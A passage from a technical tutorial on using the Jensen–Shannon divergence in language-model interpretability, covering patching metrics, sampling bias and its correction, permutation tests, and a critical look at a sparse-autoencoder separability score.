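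The search matched the control closely to the real intervention for Qwen2.5-7B, with JSDs of 0.231 and 0.234. Ferrara doesn't name the unit, but the comparison doesn't depend on it. For Mistral-7B, the control overshot by about 40%, at 0.080 against 0.057. Under the square rule, a vector about 16% shorter would have matched the intervention, but real models may not respond so smoothly. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that GPT-2's output distribution changed sharply only after the replacement exceeded 40% of the original activation. Near such a threshold, a small error in length could cause a large error in JSD.

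For the other six models, the only random vectors had length one and were not matched for impact, which limits what the results can show. Phi-4, for example, reported a change in 58% of trials with a random vector and 30% of trials with the real intervention. Ferrara takes this as a sign that reports respond to disturbance in general, not to the specific object altered. That may be right, but without matching, the random vector may have disturbed Phi-4 more than the real intervention did.

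The study's main result doesn't depend on this control. No model's reports distinguished real interventions from trials with no intervention by more than a negligible margin. Qwen2.5-7B had the best-matched control, but in nearly every trial it answered that nothing had changed, so the quality of the match barely affected its result.

Two interventions can also have the same average JSD but disturb the predictions differently. Over a text of 50 tokens, the average is 0.02 bits both for an intervention that completely changes only one prediction and for one that shifts every prediction by 0.02 bits. Only the first would produce an obvious error. Ferrara's method also records the largest JSD at any position, which would reveal the difference.

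Yan and colleagues used a partly matched control in their personalization study. To test whether their chosen layers mattered, they removed the direction associated with a hint from the hidden states. In Qwen3-8B, with hints about both race and age, removing the race direction reduced the share of race-associated films by 6 percentage points, while a random change of the same size at each token raised it by 0.9 points. By Ferrara's argument, this control could still be too weak, and it did change the plots of the recommended films much less than removing the race direction did. When they made both changes five times as strong, the random change also affected the recommendations, but only removing the race direction reduced the share of race-associated films, so general damage is an unlikely explanation for the reduction.

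### Averaging over prompts

When two conditions swap their answers to two prompts, as in the earlier yes-or-no example, the mean of the per-prompt JSDs is 1 bit but the JSD of the averaged predictions is 0. Both figures measure how much you can learn about the condition from one token sampled from the model's prediction. The mean assumes you also know the prompt, which lets you identify the condition with certainty. Without the prompt, you learn nothing from the token because each answer is equally likely under both conditions.

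The mean of the per-prompt JSDs is the right figure for patching, because a patch acts on one run at a time. The JSD of the averaged predictions suits questions about the overall mix of outputs, such as whether users who hint at their age get, as a group, a different selection of films.

If the mean per-prompt JSD is large but the JSD between the averaged distributions is small, this suggests that the changes have no common direction. A large per-prompt mean calls for caution when the conditions differ in wording, because almost any rewording changes individual predictions a little. A suitable baseline for comparing hinted and neutral conversations is the per-prompt mean between two differently worded neutral conversations.

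The same issue arises when averaging the share of a gap that a patch closes. Suppose a patch reduces the JSD from 0.40 to 0.10 bits on one pair of prompts and leaves it at 0.04 bits on another. The mean share closed is 37.5% (the average of 75% and 0%), but the patch has closed 68% of the total JSD. Yan and colleagues averaged the shares so that a few strongly affected pairs wouldn't dominate. This gives equal weight to pairs that had little JSD to begin with, a problem they limited by excluding pairs with low baselines.

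### Logit difference, KL divergence and the JSD

When the researcher knows which two answers to compare, the logit difference is usually a better measure for patching. It is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one, for example "Paris" minus "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures and trust the logit difference most when the results conflict. Their main argument is that transformer components add their outputs to the hidden state, and the logit difference is nearly a linear function of that state. A given output therefore changes the logit difference by about the same amount whatever the other components add.

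The JSD and KL divergence don't have this property. The table shows a prediction with two possible tokens as the logit difference moves in equal steps from 5 to −5. Both measures compare each prediction with the starting one, and the KL divergence averages over the starting prediction.

| Logit difference | Probability of the first token | JSD (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 0 | 0 |
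| 2.5 | 92.4% | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| −2.5 | 7.6% | 0.77 | 3.64 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.94 | 7.12 |

The first step produces 3% of the final JSD and the third step produces about half of it. If four components each contributed one step, their apparent importance would depend on the order in which the researcher patched them. A sharp rise in either divergence doesn't necessarily mean the network has a threshold. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* found a step-like curve for KL divergence even with a linear change just before the output layer, where little of the network remains that could create a threshold.

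The logit difference can also give false positives, because a patch that damages the model and makes its prediction more uniform can raise the difference by lowering the incorrect answer's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately. The logit difference compares only two tokens, so it misses changes to any others. It is also unaffected by a component that raises the logits of all names equally, which is useful when the question is which name the model will choose.

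KL divergence compares whole distributions. Heimersheim and Nanda note that it penalises any departure from the original prediction, including an improvement. This helps when some components work against the correct answer. If a researcher judges a set of components by the logit difference, leaving out these harmful components can make an incomplete set appear to reproduce the model's full performance. However, KL divergence also picks up variation unrelated to the task.

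Zhang and Nanda compared measures on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the model should predict "Mary". Earlier work had found two attention heads in GPT-2 small that make the model less likely to predict the correct name. With prompts that swapped the names, the logit difference and KL divergence each detected both heads, but the probability of the correct name missed one. That probability was already only 3% in the swapped run, so a head that worked against the correct name could lower it by at most three percentage points.

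The JSD is more sensitive than probability here but less sensitive than KL divergence. Suppose the original run gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%, the swapped run gives "Mary" 3%, and a harmful head lowers this to 1%. As a share of the original gap, the effect is −2% by probability, −8% by the JSD, −20% by the logit difference and −35% by KL divergence. A score that sets negative values to zero, like the one in the personalization study, would be zero for this head.

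When a prompt asks for a film recommendation, there is no correct answer, and the relevant titles vary from prompt to prompt. A divergence over the whole vocabulary is therefore more suitable than a logit difference, which would require choosing two titles in advance. The choice between KL divergence and the JSD is less clear. Patching has a natural reference, the prediction that the patch is meant to restore, so the JSD's symmetry matters little. The JSD's upper bound prevents a few near-zero probabilities from dominating an average, but it also makes large effects hard to tell apart.

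### Rare tokens and harmless rewording

The JSD measures how much the probabilities differ, regardless of how much the difference matters. If an intervention raises the probability of beginning a dangerous instruction from 0.1% to 1%, the JSD from this change is only 0.003 bits, even though the model would begin that instruction ten times as often over many conversations. The logit difference between that token and an unaffected one rises by 2.3, so a researcher who knew which token to watch would easily see the change.

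By contrast, suppose a model begins its answer with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Certainly" 10% of the time, and a different prompt reverses these figures. The JSD is 0.53 bits, about 170 times as large, even if the rest of the answer is the same.

Grouping tokens before computing the JSD can remove the second problem. If "Sure" and "Certainly" count as one outcome, the JSD between those predictions falls to zero. The groups have to reflect the question, and the researcher should fix them before seeing the results, since the choice of groups can make almost any difference disappear. Grouping doesn't give rare outcomes more weight, so the researcher needs to report the probability of any rare but important token or behaviour separately. When the wording of a whole answer can vary, the researcher has to generate complete answers and compare their content, as Yan and colleagues did with the film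 plots.

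## Estimating the divergence from a finite sample

Comparing a neuron's values under two conditions requires estimating both distributions from recorded values. This adds an error that comparisons of attention rows and predictions don't have. The JSD between two samples is almost always above zero, even when both come from the same distribution.

### Histograms and kernel estimates

The histogram method uses the neuron's values on $n$ inputs from each condition. It divides the range of values into $K$ bins, with the same edges for both conditions, and counts how many values from each condition fall in each bin. Dividing these counts by $n$ gives the two lists of probabilities that go into the JSD formula.

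It is easy to give the two histograms different bin edges by mistake, because many histogram functions set the range from the data they receive. Suppose a neuron's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under one condition and between 2 and 3 under the other. Fitting ten bins separately to each condition puts a probability of about 0.1 in every bin of both histograms, so the computed JSD is near 0 instead of 1 bit.

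Too few bins hide real differences, since merging outcomes can lower the JSD. For two bell curves one standard deviation apart, the JSD is 0.161 bits, but sorting the values into two bins, split halfway between the means, reduces it to 0.109 bits.

A kernel estimate replaces the bins with smooth curves. It puts a small bell curve on each recorded value and averages the curves within each condition. The two resulting densities are then compared by numerical integration. The width of the small curves, called the bandwidth, acts like the bin width. A wide bandwidth has the same effect as adding noise to every value. With a bandwidth of one standard deviation, the JSD between the two bell curves above falls to about 0.085 bits. With a bandwidth near zero, the small curves stop overlapping, and the JSD rises to 1 bit for any two samples without repeated values. *The Representation Jensen-Shannon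 Divergence* (2023) reports the same problem for a related kernel-based measure, which can be maximised by shrinking the bandwidth.

Ré and Aguirre Varela, in *A method for continuous-range sequence analysis with Jensen-Shannon divergence*, treat the continuous case as estimating the mutual information between a discrete variable (here, the condition) and a continuous one. For a single neuron, a histogram is usually good enough, and its error is easier to calculate. Whole hidden states need other methods, because even two bins per component would create far more cells than any sample could fill.

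### Why noise raises the estimate

Two samples from the same distribution usually differ by chance. Because the JSD can't be negative, these differences push its estimate above the true value of zero. The size of this bias follows from the bias in entropy. A small sample tends to look less varied than the distribution it came from, so its entropy is too low on average. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) cites Miller (1955) and Basharin (1959) for the shortfall, which is about $(K-1)/(2n)$ nats for a large sample of size $n$ over $K$ categories.

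The JSD is the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the two conditions. If the conditions don't differ, the mixture is in effect one sample of $2n$ observations, so its entropy is too low by only $(K-1)/(4n)$. The average that the formula subtracts is too low by $(K-1)/(2n)$. The estimated JSD is therefore too high by the difference:

$$\frac{K-1}{2n} - \frac{K-1}{4n} = \frac{K-1}{4n}\ \text{nats}$$

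The null value is the average JSD that sampling noise produces when both conditions have the same distribution. For 1,000 observations per condition and 20 bins, it is 0.0048 nats, or 0.0069 bits. Taking the square root of the value in bits gives a Jensen–Shannon distance of about 0.08, which makes the noise look much larger.

| Bins | Null value (bits) | Value that noise exceeds 5% of the time (bits) | Square root of the null value |
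|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0014 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.0032 | 0.0061 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.0069 | 0.0109 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.0177 | 0.0239 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.0357 | 0.0444 | 0.19 |

The table is for 1,000 observations per condition. Ten times as many observations would make the first two columns of values ten times smaller, but the square root only about three times smaller.

With 2,048 bins the formula gives 0.51 nats, or 0.74 bits, but it is no longer accurate because most bins contain at most one observation. If all the bins are equally likely, the average estimate is about 0.63 bits, so noise alone still produces more than half the maximum of 1 bit.

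The bias shrinks as the conditions' distributions overlap less. If they share no bins, every pair of samples gives exactly 1 bit, so there is no bias. Subtracting the full null value from a large JSD therefore overcorrects, although by less than 0.007 bits with 20 bins and 1,000 observations.

### The chi-squared test

The chi-squared test is the standard way to check whether two sets of counts could come from the same distribution. When the two groups are the same size, its statistic is a multiple of the chi-squared distance, and the JSD is roughly proportional to that distance when the differences are small. Grosse, Bernaola-Galvan and colleagues (2002), in *Analysis of symbolic sequences using the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, derived approximations for the mean, variance and distribution of the JSD in random sequences without correlations. They used the JSD to divide DNA into stretches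 of uniform composition.

*Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Stewart, 2019) proves the limiting result for two samples. If the conditions are the same and $n$ is large, $4n$ times the JSD in nats approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of $K-1$ squared independent standard normal values. Its mean, $K-1$, gives the null value again, and its upper 5% point gives the third column of the table.

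The approximation needs several observations per bin. Stewart repeatedly drew two samples from the same uniform distribution over 100 bins and tested whether they differed, with a threshold meant to give false alarms 5% of the time. The simple estimate gave false alarms in 42% of runs with 200 observations per sample and in none with 50. The average noise is roughly a fifth above the approximation at 200 observations and about an eighth below it at 50.

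Counting only the bins that contain an observation makes the test worse. In the case with 200 observations, it raised the false alarm rate from 42% to 75%, because a smaller $K$ lowers the threshold.

Detecting small differences also takes a lot of data. Stewart tried two distributions over 100 bins with a true JSD of 0.0035 nats (0.005 bits), about a seventh of the null value at 1,000 observations per sample. The test detected the difference in 32% of runs with 1,000 observations per sample and in 84% with 3,000. The same true JSD would be easier to detect with fewer bins.

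### Correcting the bias

The simplest correction is to subtract the null value, but this requires knowing $K$. The jackknife avoids that requirement by recomputing the estimate with each observation left out in turn. The resulting change shows how the bias depends on sample size, so the part that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ can be cancelled. With two samples, Stewart applies the jackknife to one and then the other. With 100 bins and 200 observations, this cut false alarms from 42% to 2%. The jackknife failed when there were fewer observations than bins, with false alarms in 11% of runs at 50 observations.

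The bootstrap instead imitates the sampling. It draws new samples of the original sizes, with replacement, from the recorded values of each condition and computes the JSD between them. The new samples add about as much noise to the original estimate $\hat J$ as the original samples added to the true value. If $\bar J^*$ is the average over many draws, the corrected estimate is

$$J_{\text{corrected}} = \hat J - (\bar J^* - \hat J) = 2\hat J - \bar J^*$$

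DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues (2013), in *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows*, proposed this for comparing transcripts of London criminal trials that ended in guilty and not-guilty verdicts. They sorted the words into 116 categories of meaning and compared how often each category appeared. They note the method can't work for KL divergence, because a new sample may lack a category that the other sample contains, which makes the divergence infinite.

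They recommend the bootstrap when there are at least as many observations as bins, but estimates can still be inaccurate at that minimum. They tested accuracy on entropy and mutual information, and expected the JSD to behave similarly. For the mutual information between two variables with four values each, the typical error was 0.28 bits with one observation per cell, against an average true value of 0.55 bits. With 16 observations per cell, the error fell to 0.05 bits.

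The bootstrap also gives an interval for the JSD, but the raw range of the bootstrap estimates is shifted because it includes the bias twice. If the original estimate is 0.050 bits and the bootstrap estimates average 0.057, with 95% of them between 0.041 and 0.074, the corrected estimate is 0.043. Subtracting each end of the range from 0.100, twice the original estimate, reflects the range around that estimate and gives an interval of 0.026 to 0.059 bits.

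Checking whether the raw range includes zero can't show whether the conditions differ, because nearly every new sample has a positive JSD. A corrected estimate can be negative, which usually means the true value is close to zero. Setting negative estimates to zero before averaging over many neurons would bring back the upward bias.

None of this works as well when larger samples keep producing new outcomes, as they do with words in generated text. The approximation in *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) uses the number of different words expected in each sample, which grows with sample size. *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (2015) finds that the bias then falls more slowly than $1/n$. For example, if a word's frequency is proportional to one over the square of its rank, four times as much text only halves the bias. The bias also fell slowly with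 three more sophisticated entropy estimators. A neuron's values don't have this problem if the number of bins stays fixed.

### Permutation tests and correlated tokens

A permutation test finds the null value from the data instead of a formula. Pool the inputs from both conditions, assign the condition labels at random while keeping the group sizes, and recompute the JSD with the same bins. After 1,000 shuffles, the average is the null value. The p-value, the probability of a JSD at least as large as the measured one if the labels made no difference, is

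$$\text{p-value} = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with a JSD at least as large as the measured one}}{1 + \text{number of shuffles}}$$

The test works with kernel estimates as well as histograms, and it doesn't need many observations in each bin. But shuffling has to keep together any observations that depend on each other.

Tokens from one prompt usually share a topic and a style, so a neuron's values on them are correlated. Suppose each condition has 100 prompts of 50 tokens. With 20 bins, the formula for 5,000 independent observations per condition gives a null value of 0.0014 bits. If a neuron had the same value on every token of a prompt, each condition would effectively have only 100 observations, and the null value would be 0.069 bits. Even if the correlation between tokens of the same prompt in whether their values fall in a given bin is only 0.1, the null value is about six times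 what the formula gives.

Shuffling individual tokens hides this problem. Each shuffled group gets about half the tokens from every prompt, so the two groups are far more alike than two separate sets of prompts would be. This makes the shuffled JSDs too small, and an ordinary difference between prompts looks like an effect of the condition. Shuffling whole prompts avoids this because it keeps each prompt's tokens in the same group.

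DeDeo and colleagues found a similar problem with their trial transcripts. If words came independently from the pooled distribution for a verdict, reading more of a trial would make its verdict easier to predict. When they drew the words from a single trial, the prediction error rose instead. They suggest that there are different ways to be found guilty, each with its own vocabulary, so no single trial resembles the average of all guilty trials.

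The right unit to shuffle depends on how the prompts were constructed. If 100 prompts come from ten templates, and each template belongs to one condition, the shuffle should reassign labels to whole templates. If every prompt has a matched version under the other condition, it should swap labels within each pair. The bootstrap should resample the same units, either whole templates or whole pairs. When prompts differ greatly in length, averaging per-prompt histograms keeps a few long prompts from dominating the estimate.

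With few prompts, the test can't give strong evidence, however many tokens the prompts contain. Ten prompts can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, and swapping the two groups leaves the JSD unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.8%. A low p-value also doesn't show that the condition itself caused the difference, since the two sets of prompts may differ in other ways.

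### The largest of many features

Researchers usually compute the JSD for thousands of neurons and report the largest value, rather than choosing a neuron in advance. The largest of many noisy estimates is high even if none of the neurons responds to the condition.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite hidden states as a few active units out of many, may have 65,536 of these units, called features. Treat each one as having two states, active or silent. With 1,000 observations per condition, noise gives an average JSD of $1/(4n)$, or 0.00025 nats. The largest of $M$ independent features will be close to the value that a single feature exceeds with probability $1/M$. For two states, the chi-squared distribution gives

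$$\text{largest JSD from noise} \approx \frac{2\ln M - \ln(\pi \ln M)}{4n}\ \text{nats}$$

For 65,536 features this is about 0.0047 nats, or 0.0067 bits, almost 19 times the average. Because $M$ appears only inside logarithms, doubling the number of features adds only about 0.0003 nats. With 20 bins per feature instead of two states, the largest value is about 0.020 bits, around three times the average.

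These figures assume that every feature is active often enough for the chi-squared approximation to hold. A feature that is active in only five of the 2,000 observations can't have a JSD above about 0.0017 nats, even if all five are under one condition. Real features also overlap in what they respond to, so there are effectively fewer than 65,536 independent chances.

A permutation test can account for both problems. For each shuffle of the prompts, the test computes the JSD of every feature and records only the largest. The measured maximum is convincing if few of the shuffled maxima reach it. Applying the same shuffle to all features preserves the overlap between them. Usually 1,000 shuffles are enough for the maximum, while testing each feature separately, with a 5% chance of any false alarm across all 65,536, would require over 1.3 million. If the features have very different null values,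 the noisiest will supply most of the maxima, so it is better to convert each JSD to a p-value first.

Even when a top feature reflects a real difference, its estimated JSD is probably too high, because the search favours features that scored high partly by chance. The remedy is to select features on one set of prompts, measure them again on new prompts, and report the second value. A feature that reached 0.0047 nats purely by chance will average 0.00025 nats on 1,000 new observations per condition, and will exceed 0.001 nats less than 5% of the time. If 20 features are remeasured, each should meet a significance threshold of 0.25% instead of 5%.

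Trying several layers, token positions or bin widths and keeping the best result is also a search. Either each shuffle has to repeat the whole search, or the new prompts have to be used only after every choice has been made.

### Unequal groups, outliers and zeros

If the groups have $n_1$ and $n_2$ observations but equal weight in the mixture, Stewart's result gives a null value of

$$\frac{K-1}{8}\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)\ \text{nats}$$

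The null value depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. With 20 bins, it is 0.019 bits for groups of 200 and 1,800, compared with 0.0069 bits for two groups of 1,000. Ranking concepts by raw JSD will therefore tend to put rare concepts at the top. Subtracting each comparison's own null value removes this bias without discarding any data, although the estimates for rare concepts remain noisier.

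Weighting the conditions by their sample sizes makes the null value depend only on the total number of observations, but it changes what the JSD measures and lowers its maximum. Unequal sample sizes also affect kernel estimates. Common rules for choosing the bandwidth use a wider one for a smaller sample, so applying them to each condition separately smooths the two differently. Using one bandwidth for both prevents this.

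With equal-width bins, a single outlier can hide a difference between the conditions. Suppose all but one of a neuron's values lie between −2 and 2, and the other is 100. Twenty equal bins from −2 to 100 are each 5.1 wide, so all the ordinary values fall into the first bin and the JSD is almost zero, however different the conditions are. Deleting the outlier could remove a real effect. It is better to choose edges that put the same number of pooled values in each bin, so that the outlier falls into the top bin with other high values. The edges must come from the pooled values because, if each condition had its own edges, every bin would hold the same share of both conditions' values and the JSD would be zero.

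Equal-count bins fail when most values are exactly zero, as they are for SAE features and some neurons, because many of the bin edges then fall at zero. A kernel estimate is no better, because it spreads the zeros over nearby values and makes the result depend on the bandwidth. Exact zeros should have their own bin, and the other bins should cover only the active values.

The chain rule that separated the attention sink from the rest of a row then splits the JSD into a part for how often the neuron is active and a part for how strongly. With 1,000 observations per condition, a neuron active on 2% of them has only about 20 active values, so two or three bins are enough for those. If a neuron is active 2% of the time under one condition and 4% under the other, this difference contributes 0.0025 bits to the JSD. With two bins, zero and active, noise alone exceeds 0.0014 bits only 5% of the time,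 so 0.0025 bits stands out clearly. With 20 bins, noise alone gives an average of about 0.007 bits, and the difference can't be reliably distinguished from it.

### A procedure for one neuron or many

1. Decide what the independent units are, usually whole prompts, and set some aside for confirmation if you plan to search.
2. Record the values for both conditions and check how many are exactly zero.
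3. Give exact zeros their own bin and divide the pooled remaining values into bins with equal counts. Ten to 20 bins in total suit 1,000 independent observations per condition, but use fewer if most values are zero.
4. Compute the JSD with equal weights, then repeat it for at least 1,000 shuffles of the units. If you are searching, record the largest value in each shuffle.
5. Subtract the average of the neuron's own shuffled values, and get an interval by redrawing whole units and reflecting the range.
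6. Measure any neuron you found by searching again on the units you set aside, with the same bin edges.
7. Report the raw and corrected JSD, the null value, the p-value and the interval, along with the numbers of units, observations, bins and candidates.

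## Scoring single neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. One way to find such neurons is to list the most active neurons for each concept and pick those that appear on every list. But this method ignores how active a neuron is for each concept. Suppose a neuron's values average 20 on sports stories and 40 on business stories, with a standard deviation of 5 on both. The neuron is active for both topics, but the means are four standard deviations apart, so the JSD is 0.91 bits, and guessing the topic from a single value would be wrong only 2.3% of the time.

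Fereidouni and colleagues started with lists of this kind. For each concept, they listed the 80 neurons with the highest mean activation, then divided the number of neurons that appeared on every list by the number that appeared on at least one. For four parts of speech in the model Gemma-2-2B, this ratio was about 38%. The distributions of the shared neurons ranged from fully overlapping to clearly separate, so they replaced the ratio with a score based on the Jensen–Shannon distance.

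A neuron's value is less informative when a text mixes topics. The 2025 preprint by Fereidouni and colleagues gives the values of three well-separated neurons on six mixed news stories. One neuron had a value of −12.18 on a business story about software for the US Air Force and −12.35 on a world-news story about a hurricane, so a value near −12 doesn't show a story's main topic. Both stories also touch on science and technology, and the researchers attribute the neuron's values to a shift towards that second topic.

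### Sparse autoencoders

A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is that a network represents more properties than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each hidden state as a few active features. It has many more features than the hidden state has neurons, so each property could have its own feature.

The encoder multiplies the hidden state $x$ by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies a function $\phi$ that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder then rebuilds an approximation of the hidden state from the few that remain:

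$$h = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each component of $h$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction the feature adds to the rebuilt hidden state. Some SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest activations, while others set every activation below a learned threshold to zero.

A feature doesn't always match one concept. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) describes two common problems. One SAE may split a property among several features where another uses only one. A specific feature may also absorb part of a general one. For example, a feature for animals might not activate on texts about dogs because the SAE has a separate feature for dogs.

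### The concept separability score

For a neuron or feature whose activations have the distributions $p_1,\dots,p_k$ under $k$ concepts, Fereidouni and colleagues take the square root of the equal-weight JSD after dividing it by its maximum:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{JSD}(p_1,\dots,p_k)}{\log_2 k}}$$

The concept separability score of a layer is the average of $D$ over all its neurons or features and ranges from 0 to 1.

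They computed it for Gemma-2-2B with four SAEs, and for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with one SAE. The five datasets cover parts of speech (4 classes), news topics from AG News (4), emotions (6), encyclopedia categories from DBpedia (14) and types of named entity (7). The table's SAE rows give the approximate number of features and the average number active at once.

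| Model | Parts of speech | AG News | Emotions | DBpedia | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no SAE | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| Gemma, 16k features, 116 active | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| Gemma, 16k features, 285 active | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| Gemma, 65k features, 93 active | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |
| Gemma, 65k features, 197 active | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
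| DeepSeek, no SAE | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.291 | 0.436 | 0.325 |
| DeepSeek, with SAE | 0.597 | 0.698 | 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.698 |

Every SAE scored higher than its base model on every dataset. The scores are the same in the preprint and in the version that Fereidouni and colleagues published in March 2026 in the proceedings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

The score is a distance, the square root of JSD divided by its maximum, so the differences are proportionally larger in bits. On DBpedia, where the maximum JSD is 3.81 bits, a neuron with the base model's average score of 0.405 has a JSD of 0.62 bits. Features with the two SAE average scores, 0.621 and 0.680, have JSDs of 1.47 and 1.76 bits.

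$D$ reaches its theoretical maximum only when a neuron has a separate range of values for every concept, so a high $D$ doesn't mean that the neuron responds to only one. A neuron with one range for a single DBpedia category and another for the other 13 identifies that category perfectly. Most researchers would regard it as a good example of a single-concept neuron, but its $D$ is only 0.31, which is below the base model's average.

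### Separability and concept removal

Fereidouni and colleagues also tested whether higher scores go with more selective control. They had the models label texts and tried to make the models fail on one concept while still recognising the others. They measured selectivity as the fall in accuracy on the target concept minus the average fall on the others.

The bluntest method, full masking, sets the neurons most active for the target concept to zero. Four partial methods weaken activations instead. One of these, which Fereidouni and colleagues introduced, is Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP). For each activation $x$ it computes the probability that $x$ came from the target concept $c$, treating all concepts as equally likely beforehand, and removes that share of the activation:

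$$\pi_c(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{\sum_i p_i(x)}, \qquad x_{\text{new}} = \bigl(1-\pi_c(x)\bigr)\,x$$

APP shrinks a value that has a 90% chance of coming from the target concept to a tenth of its size, and shrinks a value equally likely under four concepts by only a quarter. It leaves values more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target's mean unchanged, because the density estimates there are unreliable. JSD is a natural predictor of how well APP works because it measures how much information the activation carries about the concept on average.

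On AG News, APP lowered the base Gemma model's accuracy by 36 percentage points on the target topic and 1 point on the others. With the SAE that has 65k features, 93 of them active, the drops were 62 and 2 points. On parts of speech, full masking with the same SAE lowered accuracy by 68 points for both the target and the others, so it wasn't selective. In the DeepSeek model, APP raised perplexity by 1.3 to 7.1 with an SAE and by less than 0.3 without one.

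Across all models and datasets, the separability score correlated at 0.771 with the average selectivity of the partial methods and at 0.657 with that of full masking. Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that higher separability reliably predicts more selective removal.

This claim is too strong, because the correlation pools ten results from base models with 25 from SAEs. The base models average 0.35 in score and 0.11 in selectivity with partial methods, while the SAEs average 0.58 and 0.35. Anything else that differs between the two groups, such as how many units are active at once, would also correlate with selectivity. Recalculating from the published tables gives a correlation of about 0.56 for the SAEs alone.

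Even that figure mixes easy datasets with hard ones. Among the four Gemma SAEs, compared within each dataset, the correlation falls to about 0.3. On DBpedia, the four SAEs rank in the same order by score and by selectivity, but for parts of speech, the SAE with the lowest score, 0.425, allowed the most selective removal. The results support using an SAE instead of the base model when selectivity matters most, but they give little reason to choose one SAE over another by its score.

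The DeepSeek results on emotions look like a clear exception. The SAE raised the score from 0.291 to 0.643 but raised the average selectivity of the partial methods only from 0.08 to 0.09. This may be because the model's accuracy could fall only a little, as all five methods lowered accuracy on the target emotion by the same 9.8 points. The model's confidence fell much more selectively with the SAE.

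### Features active for only one concept

Fereidouni and colleagues add a rule that a neuron whose activations all come from one concept scores 1. They don't report how often the rule applies or how much it affects the averages, so the possible effects described here are inferred from the rule itself.

The rule makes sense only if zeros don't count as activations. A feature that is inactive for a concept has the value zero on every input for that concept, so if zeros counted, every feature would have activations from every concept. The score therefore seems to compare an SAE feature's values only on the inputs where it is active. A base neuron is active on every input, so its score covers all of them, and the two scores don't measure quite the same thing.

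Under this rule, a feature's score doesn't depend on its firing rate, the share of inputs on which it is active. A feature that fires only on texts in one DBpedia category scores 1, whether it fires on all of them, 2% of them, or just one. If zeros counted as values, the feature that fires on every text in the category would score 0.31, and the other two would score much less.

This could account for much of the SAEs' advantage. Suppose the features that the rule doesn't cover average 0.405 on DBpedia, the same as the base model's neurons. The SAE average would still reach 0.621 if 36% of its features fired for only one category, and 0.680 if 46% did.

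Splitting a feature can also raise the average score without adding any information. Suppose an SAE has ten features, one of which fires for only one concept and scores 1, while the other nine score 0.4, giving an average of 0.46. If a wider SAE splits the first feature into five, each firing on different texts about the same concept, all five score 1 and the average rises to 0.61.

The published scores fit this explanation but don't prove it. The Gemma SAE with 65k features and 93 active has the lowest average firing rate of the four, about 0.14%, and the highest score on every dataset. The SAE with 16k features and 285 active has the highest rate, 1.7%, and the lowest score on every dataset. Features that fire rarely are more likely to fire for only one concept by chance, and few active values also increase the upward bias of the estimate. But Fereidouni and colleagues argue that sparsity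 makes features more specific, which would produce the same pattern.

The removal experiments can't settle the question, because they exclude any feature that fires on less than 10% of the inputs for a concept. If about 93 features are active on each input, at most about 930 of the 65,536 can pass this threshold. The score is an average over all the features in the layer, so the experiments leave out nearly all of the features that determine it.

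A simple check would be to report the share of features that score 1 by the rule and the average score without them. The code is public, so other researchers could do this. Another option is to weight features unequally. Suvorikova and colleagues compare SAEs by weighting each feature by its mean squared activation, which they call its energy. If a feature splits into several that fire on separate inputs, their energies add up to the original's. In the example with ten features, the weighted average stays at 0.46 if the feature that splits has a tenth of the total energy.

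### The JSD between firing rates

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, ignores the level of activation and records only whether each feature fires. If a feature fires on a share $p_A$ of one dataset and $p_B$ of another, its JSD is

$$j = H_2\!\left(\frac{p_A+p_B}{2}\right) - \tfrac12 H_2(p_A) - \tfrac12 H_2(p_B)$$

where $H_2$ is the coin entropy used earlier. Firing rates of 30% and 10% give 0.047 bits. Rates of 2% and 0% give only 0.010 bits, although the rule of Fereidouni and colleagues would give this feature the maximum score.

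The low value is reasonable for a single observation. The second feature is inactive on 98% of inputs from the first dataset and on all inputs from the second, so observing it once usually gives almost no information about which dataset an input came from. The lowest achievable error in guessing the dataset is 49%, compared with 40% for the feature with firing rates of 30% and 10%.

To compare two datasets across all features, Morise adds up the features' JSDs. This sum can exceed the JSD between the distributions of the whole feature vector, which is at most 1 bit for two equally weighted datasets. If ten features fire on every input from one dataset and on none from the other, the sum is 10 bits, even though any one feature identifies the dataset and makes the other nine redundant.

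The sum can be too high even when the features are independent within each dataset. Two such features with 0.5 bits each may give only 0.71 bits together, as with the two independent observations discussed earlier. Sampling noise also inflates the sum. With 1,000 observations per dataset, 10,000 features that fire reasonably often would give a sum of about 3.6 bits even if the datasets didn't differ.

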